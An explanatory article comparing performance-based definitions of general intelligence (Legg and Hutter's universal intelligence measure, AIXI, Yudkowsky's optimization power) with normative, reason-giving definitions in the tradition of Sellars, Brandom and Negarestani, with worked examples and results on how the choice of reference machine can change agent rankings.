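# Universal Intelligence Measures and Normative Definitions of General Intelligence

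## Two ways of saying what general intelligence is

General intelligence distinguishes systems that can handle almost any kind of problem from those that can handle only a few kinds. One long-running disagreement about what it consists of concerns the role of reasons. Performance definitions measure a system's intelligence by the range of situations in which it reaches its goals. Normative definitions also require that others can hold the system to norms of reasoning, so that it can say why it believes or does something, can defend that answer, and gives up the belief or aim if the defence fails.

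The performance definitions discussed here date from the 2000s. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter based theirs on Hutter's earlier work on an ideal learning agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) equated intelligence with efficient optimization. The normative approach is older. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars laid its foundations in the 1950s, Robert Brandom developed it into a theory of language in the 1990s, and the philosopher Reza Negarestani applied it to artificial general intelligence in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

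Two imaginary systems show how the definitions differ. The winner succeeds at every task it is given, whether that is a chess match, a takeover bid or a vaccine, but it can't give reasons for its moves and has no view on whether the task was worth doing. The reasoner is worse at nearly all of these tasks, losing chess games and misjudging markets, but it can explain why it made a move, admit that its explanation was poor, and drop an aim it can no longer defend.

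For Legg and Hutter, and for Yudkowsky, the winner is far more intelligent than the reasoner. They credit skill at justification only where it helps a system achieve its goals, as it might in a courtroom. Legg and Hutter describe their attitude as "simply to not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". Sellars's heirs give the opposite verdict. In a public conversation at the launch of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani and the book's editor, Robin Mackay, went through a hierarchy whose lowest level is problem solving and other task-directed behaviour. The winner stays at this level. The next level is mind, which gives the world an intelligible structure. Negarestani places intelligence proper above mind, and its role is to settle what to think and what to do with the mind's capacities.

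A performance definition still gives the reasoner a score, only a lower one, but a normative definition rules out the winner as the wrong kind of thing, however often it wins. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a recent statement of the normative position, gives the example of a flight controller. However effective and reliable the controller is, its performance is operational and does not make it a normative agent, and no increase in computing power would change that. The two kinds of definition also use the word "general" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys scales of generality that run from mastery of one family of related tasks, such as board games, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. These scales give more weight to what a system achieves than to how it achieves it. For Negarestani, generality has more to do with what a system can call into question, including its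 own faculties and purposes.

This contrast is open to an objection. An agent that succeeds at every task could be asked to justify itself, and it would presumably give answers that satisfied the questioner. A defender of the performance view can therefore treat giving reasons as one more task. The philosophers reply that the agent could satisfy the questioner without being bound by anything it had said. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference is real.

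The choice of definition affects what counts as general, which systems rank highly, and what follows for the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The candidates for ranking include some odd ones, such as natural selection and markets, which achieve a great deal without explaining any of it. A critic may suspect that the argument about danger uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals in one step and the capacity to reason about goals in another. Yudkowsky replies in *Optimization* that an AI could still wipe people out even if they called it "not really intelligent".

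### Agents, environments and goals

Performance definitions use very few terms, and Legg and Hutter introduce most of them with a game. A device tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The device then tosses two more coins.

The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The device is the environment, which receives the actions and returns observations (how the coins landed) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" makes 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for either of the other guesses. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the best guess,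 and a player who keeps count will find this out. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits the same scheme. Legg and Hutter use it to make their working definition of intelligence precise. Under that definition, which they had already drawn from psychologists' accounts of human intelligence, an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments.

Legg and Hutter use reward instead of telling the agent what to do because instructions require language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it treats until it works out what earns them. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense the trainer can set it any goal. Legg and Hutter do not dwell on the fact that, under this arrangement, the environment determines what is rewarded and the agent has no say in it. A coin-guesser who decided after some thought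 that dollars were not worth having, and stopped trying, would get a bad score.

The word "agent" also covers more here than it does in ordinary speech. Legg and Hutter's agent is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A program that prints the digits of the square root of *e* qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson use the word only for an entity capable of deliberation and action, which rules out the program. Some arguments about whether a machine is "really" an agent are probably just disagreements about which definition to use.

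Yudkowsky uses a preference ordering where Legg and Hutter use reward. An ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, and carries no other information. If someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam, their ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or nearly as bad as Amsterdam. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, judges how well a system has done by how small a share of all possible outcomes ranks at least as high as the one it brought about. Hardly any arrangement of the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla is a working car, so whatever process produced one hit a very small target.

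Yudkowsky allows an ordering in this sense to be implicit, without any mind representing it. An observer then infers the ordering from what the system does and checks whether it helps predict what the system does next. Steele and Stefánsson report that most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists takes preferences only to represent choice behaviour. Yudkowsky needs something close to the economists' notion. Under the philosophers' notion, natural selection would have no preferences, because it makes no judgements.

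### Definition and test

People who argue about AI often confuse a definition of intelligence, which states what it is, with a test, which measures how much of it something has. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they offer a definition (no computer could work out the exact score), and they defend the distinction by comparing intelligence with randomness.

Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians run a batch of tests, and a sequence may pass them all yet contain a pattern that none of them can detect. If "random" meant "passes these tests", a programmer could write a program to generate a passing sequence, which would count as random even though every digit follows a rule. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should state the concept in its strongest form and then look for better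 tests, rather than weaken the concept to fit the tests available.

Intelligence tests are open to the same abuse. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, which is more defensible than it sounds as long as only people take the tests. Unlike a person, a computer program could consist only of routines for continuing number series and solving verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else. The normative definition also has to be kept separate from the evidence that a system meets it. Responding well to objections in a conversation is evidence that a system can answer for what it says, but the definition does not equate intelligence with having such conversations.

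Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares definitions using a method proposed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when we replace a vague everyday word with a precise concept, we should ask whether the replacement is close enough to the old usage, exact, simple, and fruitful for further work. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement is true. For example, zoologists did well to adopt a concept of fish that excludes whales, even though the everyday word once included them. Chen assesses six families of definition by these criteria, from IQ scores through reward to prediction, and favours prediction combined with the ability to benefit from it. None of the six makes giving reasons a condition of intelligence. Negarestani also admires Carnap's method but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that "mind" means different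 things at different levels and no single account will explain them all.

Carnap's own test case was probability. He found that people who argued over the word had two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. The same may be true of intelligence. If so, each side has a good definition of a different concept, and arguments go wrong when people switch between the two without saying so.

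### Regularity and norm

The normative definitions rest on a distinction between behaving regularly and following a norm. A cashier who owes a customer seven dollars in change and hands over six has made a mistake. If the cashier does this every time, the behaviour is regular but still wrong, so what the cashier ought to do cannot be the same as what the cashier regularly does. When a planet strays from its predicted path, by contrast, the mistake is in the prediction, and astronomers revise it.

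The customer can also object, and the cashier can reply, for example by counting again and paying the missing dollar, or by pointing out that the bag cost extra. A vending machine may conform to the norm by giving correct change more reliably than any cashier. But it can't reply to an objection, so when it gives the wrong change, the customer complains to the company that runs it. Philosophers in Sellars's line want a definition of intelligence to capture this difference between conforming to a norm and being answerable to it.

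A sceptic will say that complaints are regular behaviour too, so a norm is only a pattern of conduct plus a pattern of correction. Brandom objects that corrections can themselves be mistaken, as when a customer complains about correct change. He also uses an argument, going back to Wittgenstein, that any finite run of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules, and we cannot tell from the behaviour alone which of them the next step would break.

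Legg and Hutter face the same problem. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 yields the same four numbers and then 58. In their view, 10 is the intelligent answer because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and they build that preference into their measure. A follower of Brandom could accept this explanation and still point out that "prefer the simplest" is a norm, which a reasoner can apply well or badly and may have to defend.

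### Two senses of "normative"

The performance side also has norms, which causes confusion because decision theorists call their subject normative too. Steele and Stefánsson describe normative decision theory as the study of the criteria that an agent's preferences should satisfy in any situation. They call this a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which values are appropriate.

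The standard example is a traveller who would swap a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay ten dollars to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. After three trades, each in line with the traveller's own preferences, the traveller holds the original ticket and is ten dollars poorer. Decision theorists call such circular preferences irrational without having to judge which destination is best.

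Legg and Hutter apply a standard of this sort when they distinguish intelligence from luck. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each one. The player gets the note only by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes", unaware that the stranger intends to shoot whoever says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern says "no" and survives. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. So even under a performance definition, the right choice can end badly. But this is a standard for choosing means, and the game fixes the end, which is to collect the money.

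When philosophers who follow Sellars call a definition normative, they mean that it defines a thinker as something answerable to norms, whether or not it lives up to them. Such a definition doesn't prescribe how to choose. The circular traveller breaks decision theory's rules but is still a thinker, as anyone can confirm by pointing out the lost ten dollars and listening to the traveller's response. On this view, the winner might follow every one of those rules without being a thinker.

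Yudkowsky's position brings the two senses closer together than this makes them sound. In evolution, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and *Optimization* concludes that nobody can interpret a system in such a cycle as optimizing anything. On this view, a consistent ordering is part of what makes something an optimizer, rather than advice to one. But the requirement is only that an observer can find a stable ordering in what the system does. A system can meet it without having to justify that ordering to anyone.

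## Legg and Hutter's measure of reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter built their measure by collecting psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, keeping what these had in common, and turning each part of the result into mathematics. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, considered judgement, which he also called practical sense, the fundamental faculty. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg defined it as the skill of getting what one wants out of life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. In ten such definitions, Legg and Hutter found an individual that interacts with something outside itself, succeeds at it, and learns along the way. Success implies that the individual has a goal, and learning implies that it didn't know everything in advance. They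 summarized this as: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

Some psychologists also name particular abilities. David Wechsler's definition mentions thinking rationally, and a statement that 52 experts signed lists reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter agree that an agent without these abilities would achieve fewer goals. But they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that capacities no human has could produce the same effect. Their informal definition therefore already makes reasoning a means of getting results rather than part of what intelligence is. A follower of Sellars would object here, since the equations only make that definition precise.

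Legg and Hutter also leave out efficiency, which they regard as a goal for engineers rather than part of the concept of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil and others define intelligence as making good use of limited resources, but Legg and Hutter reply that people don't normally judge it that way. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

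### Agents and environments as functions

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and the agent responds with an action *a*. This produces a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃… The agent, π, is a function from the history so far to a probability for each available action. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's second action is a₂, given that history.

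It doesn't matter how the agent arrives at its probabilities. It may reason through its options or look up the answer in a table. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) require only that an agent can produce output and take in input that includes a reward signal. This lets them compare systems that have nothing in common internally. It also means that two agents that would act alike after every possible history are the same function π, even if only one of them weighs reasons.

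Like the agent, the environment, μ, takes the history as input. It returns a probability for each observation and reward that could come next. In the game with two fair coins, for example, μ gives a probability of 1/2 to winning the dollar after a guess of "one".

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They would have liked to admit every probability measure, but there are uncountably many, and most have no finite description. Nobody could run a test in such an environment, and an agent would find little structure in it to learn. The restriction still allows random environments. No computer can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but it can calculate that heads has a probability of 1/2, so coin tossing qualifies. They point out that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. If someone found one that was,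 they would expect to rebuild the definition on a broader model of computation.

### Goals through rewards

Legg and Hutter need a way to give an agent its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but the agent would then be limited to that one goal, and the measure has to cover many. Explaining the goal would require language, but they also want to measure dogs, flies and prediction algorithms. So they add a channel with "the simplest possible semantics", which carries a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is.

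Under this measure, an agent has to discover the goal as part of every problem. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the agent was bad at the task or never worked out what the task was. Psychologists who test animals already know this problem.

Legg and Hutter found it somewhat hard to decide where the reward should come from. The universe does not define rewards for particular agents. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain arises in the person, so perhaps reward belongs inside the agent. But an agent with full control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They conclude that the most accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treat this system as part of the environment.

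In the only two arrangements Legg and Hutter consider, either something outside the agent's control determines what counts as success, or the agent gives itself the maximum reward. Neither allows for an agent like the reasoner, which drops an aim it can no longer defend, and replacing reward with something else would not change this. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, to environments that send observations but no rewards, where the agent's goal is a fixed assignment of values to whole histories. An optimal agent still exists as long as the values are continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference.

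### Why total reward stops at 1

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second agent leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count.

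Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through rewards, usually multiply each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and as about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away, so the agent effectively plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that any fixed planning horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also want a single definition of intelligence, and this method gives a different one for each factor.

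Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of an agent in an environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Some environments give rewards early and others give them late, so the balance between present and future is part of each environment, and the measure needs no general rule for discounting future rewards.

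### Weighting environments by simplicity

Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so an average over them can't give each one the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor and give simpler environments more weight. Agents that prefer the simplest hypothesis will therefore do better on average.

According to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats any other on average when all problems have equal weight. Some critics concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives environments unequal weights.

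Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. A simple environment can still be difficult. An extremely complex environment can also be easy if it is full of intricate patterns but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, since an agent that does nothing would perform perfectly. They use complexity because Occam's razor is a way to compare models of the world, and a good model of this environment would be complicated even though a good strategy is simple.

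For complexity they use a standard quantity from computer science, Kolmogorov complexity or *K*. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print "0" in a loop. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a *K* of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

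Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each bit. Environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit one has a weight of about a billionth. These lengths depend on the reference machine, so changing the machine can change which agent scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights.

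Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives the universal intelligence of the agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. It represents the "wide range of environments" in the original sentence, and V represents the "ability to achieve". Goals have no separate term because each environment includes its own.

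### A worked example

Two example environments show how the formula behaves. The first comes from Legg and Hutter, though the bit lengths used here for both are invented. It takes 2 bits to describe. In each cycle the agent chooses "up" or "down", and from cycle 3 onwards it receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle *k* if its last two actions were different. An agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4. The second environment takes 5 bits to describe and gives a total reward of 1, but only to an agent with one particular skill. This specialist never varies its action in the first environment, so it earns nothing there.

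| Agent | Reward in the first (weight 1/4) | Reward in the second (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 1/32 |
| Coin-flipper | 1/8 | 0 | 1/32 |
| Agent with both skills | 1/4 | 1 | 3/32 |

The specialist earns four times as much reward in its environment as the alternator does in the other, but gets half the score because its environment takes three more bits to describe and so has an eighth of the weight. This result depends on the bit lengths. If the specialist's environment took 3 bits, the specialist would score 1/8 and the alternator 1/16.

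An agent that chooses at random will switch half the time, so it earns 1/8 in the first environment. Despite having no skill, it ties with the agent that specializes in the less heavily weighted environment. An agent also loses reward if it learns slowly. One that collects its first reward in cycle 6 earns only 1/32 in the first environment, an eighth of what was available.

The agent in the last row has to recognise which environment it is in and then use the right skill. An agent that instead tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to act as the alternator or as the specialist would score 3/64, half the score of the agent with both skills. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that the score of such an agent is always the average of its members' scores.

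### From random moves to foresight

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real agent, but Legg and Hutter argue for a ranking of some simple agents. They place a random agent at the bottom, at least among agents that aren't trying to do badly. It gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also has a very low score. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but the rules of chess take many more bits to describe than those of the alternation game, so that environment has a small weight. Deep Blue can do nothing useful in other environments. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

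An agent that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each observation and action ranks above Deep Blue. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up some regularity in a vast number of environments, including many of the simplest, which carry most of the weight. The ranking depends on chess being complex as well as on Deep Blue being narrow, because a specialist in a simple enough environment can beat a broader agent, as the 3-bit case showed.

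The table-learner fails at the alternation game because its table has no record of the agent's previous action. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards can solve the game and learn whatever the table-learner can, so it ranks higher.

The next example, a playground slide, requires more than memory. In cycle *k*, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next cycle and receives 2^(−k−1). Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter therefore rank foresight above memory alone. They admit that with more sophisticated agents it is usually hard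 to prove which ranks higher.

A later experiment supports the general pattern. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by writing random programs in a language with eight symbols plus an instruction for randomness. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so simpler environments automatically received more weight. They ran most agents on 10,000 samples and averaged the rewards, flipping the sign of the rewards half the time so that random behaviour would score zero. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest, they were random play, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned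 slowly. The experiment shows that an approximate version of the measure ranks simple learning programs sensibly, but it didn't include any people.

Legg and Hutter do not say how well people would score on their measure. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but it is hard to tell how they would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses and a typical computable environment is nothing like human surroundings. They suggest that people may not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention a related test in small artificial environments, where people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people.

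This possibility is awkward for a measure that started from definitions of human intelligence. One could conclude that human intelligence is less general than people like to think, or that the set of environments is too broad to capture what the psychologists meant by intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, allows for the second view. It suggests that one could restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or give such tasks more weight.

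### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The top of the scale belongs to AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in a single line. In its simplest version, for an agent that lives for *m* cycles, the action in cycle *k* is:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers AIXI's hypotheses about its environment, which are all the programs *q* that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to its actions. Shorter programs get more weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. It averages over what the environment might do next, assumes it will then choose the best action, and repeats these two steps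 up to cycle *m*, much as a chess program searches through moves and countermoves. AIXI needs no separate mechanism for learning because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum.

Legg and Hutter (2006) show in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* why no agent can have higher universal intelligence than AIXI. Suppose an environment μ is drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the agent must act without knowing which environment was drawn. The agent's expected reward is then its universal intelligence, up to a constant factor, and AIXI maximises this expected reward. Alexander and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any measure that averages performance across environments is equivalent to performance in some single environment.

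Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI was therefore bound to rank first, so its rank is not independent evidence that the measure is right.

Some agents earn more than AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the weighting, as Genewein and colleagues point out. A variant of the two-environment example shows how this happens. Suppose the environments look identical at first, and the second gives its reward of 1 only to an agent that opens with three identical moves. An agent that tries those moves, then switches to alternating if nothing happens, would earn 1 in the second environment but only 1/16 in the first, for a weighted score of 3/64. An agent that alternates from the start scores 4/64. The best agent therefore alternates, even though it earns nothing in the second environment.

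In that case no agent could have had everything. A more troubling failure concerns the conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, because AIXI may never do so if its prior weighting is badly chosen. Adding a suitable form of exploration alleviates the problem. The claim that AIXI has the highest average score is secure, but stronger claims about what it would achieve depend on details such as the prior weighting and exploration.

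No computer could run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for something would require testing all the shorter candidates. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. For the same reason, nobody can compute Υ exactly. Even if *K* were known, planning across every possible future would take far too much computation.

Hutter reports that MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. They also point out that because AIXI is incomputable, no environment it can consider contains AIXI, so it can't model itself as an object in the world.

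### What "general" means here

In this sense, an agent is general to the extent that it collects reward across the whole weighted range of computable environments. Legg and Hutter argue that no well-defined measure could be broader, because a broader one would have to include a problem that no computer could generate. Hutter adds that intelligence comes in degrees, so any line between intelligent and unintelligent agents would be arbitrary.

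Υ accounts for breadth only by taking a weighted sum of reward across many environments. It has no separate term for versatility, so the coin-flipper and the specialist could reach the same score in different ways. A very high score does require breadth, because no single environment has enough weight to produce one. But it doesn't require the kind of generality that interests Negarestani, because questioning a goal raises the score only if it earns more reward.

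### The objection that performance leaves out understanding

Legg and Hutter expected philosophers to object that a system could perform well without real intelligence, and they answer two famous arguments for this view. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside think he speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of it.

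Legg and Hutter reply that Block's objection doesn't matter to them. Such a lookup table would be absurdly inefficient, but an agent that really had a very high Υ could solve a huge range of problems, whatever was inside it. This reply is at least consistent with their earlier decision to keep efficiency out of the definition.

Legg and Hutter reply to Searle that if understanding measurably affects how well an agent does in some well-defined situation, Υ already takes it into account, because the sum includes every such situation. If it has no such effect, they argue, its presence is of no practical concern, and it isn't even clear how one would define it. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will in the same way, without denying that these exist. They expect that creativity, suitably defined, does help an agent to adapt.

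The second half of this argument depends on the purpose of the definition. Legg and Hutter say that their goal is to build powerful and flexible machines, and a property with no effect on performance is irrelevant to that goal. But someone else may want to know whether a system is bound by what it says, and the reply gives that person no reason to abandon that purpose.

Υ includes the effects of understanding, but that doesn't mean they count for much. An environment in which people question the agent about its reasons takes a far longer program to describe than the rules of chess. If chess contributes next to nothing to Deep Blue's score, then skill at answering such questions contributes even less, except where the same ability also helps in simpler environments. Legg and Hutter offer a way to give human conversation more weight, which is to measure complexity relative to a body of background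 knowledge such as Wikipedia. An environment then counts as simple if it takes few extra bits to describe once that knowledge is available. But somebody would have to choose the background knowledge, and the choice would reflect a view about which environments matter.

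## Whether the simplicity weighting gives an objective ranking

Υ depends on program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. In the two-environment example, the alternator beat the specialist by 1/16 to 1/32 because its environment took 2 bits to describe and the specialist's took 5. Suppose another machine needs 5 bits for the alternation game and 2 for the specialist's environment. The alternator then scores 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/128, and the specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. The specialist now leads by a factor of 32, although the agents and environments behave as before.

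Such a machine is easy to design because a reference machine works like a programming language, and a designer can always add a one-word command for something that takes a page in other languages. The agent with both skills still comes first after the swap, with a score of 33/128, because it earns at least as much as its rivals in both environments. The choice of machine would hardly matter if most comparisons were like this one.

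### Why the choice matters more for action than for prediction

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits.

The constant may be large. If the translators are 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero as the record grows, but for a fixed record, one can find two machines on which its complexity differs by any amount. Υ resembles the second case, because each environment is a fixed object.

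The constant does limited harm in prediction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. When it predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the rule's complexity. A worse machine adds a limited number of mistakes, and the predictor recovers from them because it receives the correct next digit whatever it predicted.

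An agent learns only about the actions it takes, and a single action may permanently rule out the others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how harmful this can be. They use a slightly different version of Υ that discounts later rewards and keeps every score between 0 and 1.

### How a bad machine misleads AIXI

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from any computable policy, or rule for acting, even one that does nothing. They describe an environment that matches AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. They then choose a machine that gives this environment a very large weight. They call the resulting weights, which a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence, a dogmatic prior.

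While AIXI follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so AIXI never gets evidence against the threat. Suppose the threatening environment starts with a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture with 1/200. For as long as AIXI obeys, it assigns about 99% probability to disobedience leading to hell. If disobeying doesn't lead to hell, it earns a reward of at most 1, so its expected value is less than 0.01. AIXI will keep to the policy whenever the ordinary mixture predicts that the policy will earn more than that. In a game that rewards correct guesses of binary digits, a policy that gets one digit in three right is good enough to keep AIXI from trying anything else, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

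An AIXI built on a bad enough universal Turing machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a version of Υ defined with a different machine. Changing the measure while keeping AIXI fixed can also give it a low score. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action earns the maximum reward forever, AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. For every computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine that gives it a score very near the maximum.

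Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI ranks first when the same machine defines both the agent and the measure, but each machine defines its own version of AIXI, and some versions do nothing.

A second construction removes the ranking for agents with a fixed lifespan. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with a string of bits before they reach the environment. Every possible string gets the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score and all agents tie. This machine is contrived, since it has to be designed for a particular lifespan and no longer guarantees a tie if the agent lives longer.

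Ranking agents across all computable environments requires weights or some other way of deciding which environments matter. The agent with both skills won on either machine because it did at least as well as its rivals in every environment in that comparison. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently in some situation, one environment leads to that situation and from then on gives the first agent a reward of 1 at every step and the second a reward of 0, while another environment does the reverse.

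### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and hope that the proofs will help people find a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by considering a random walk among universal machines, in which the chance of moving from one machine to another depends on the length of the translator. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could count as natural, but no stable pattern exists.

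Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, repeats the earlier paper's objection that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The proposal also may not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, because both of its translators are short. Leike and Hutter estimate that it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but "do nothing" is a very short policy. A rule strict enough to exclude this machine would probably exclude many harmless ones too.

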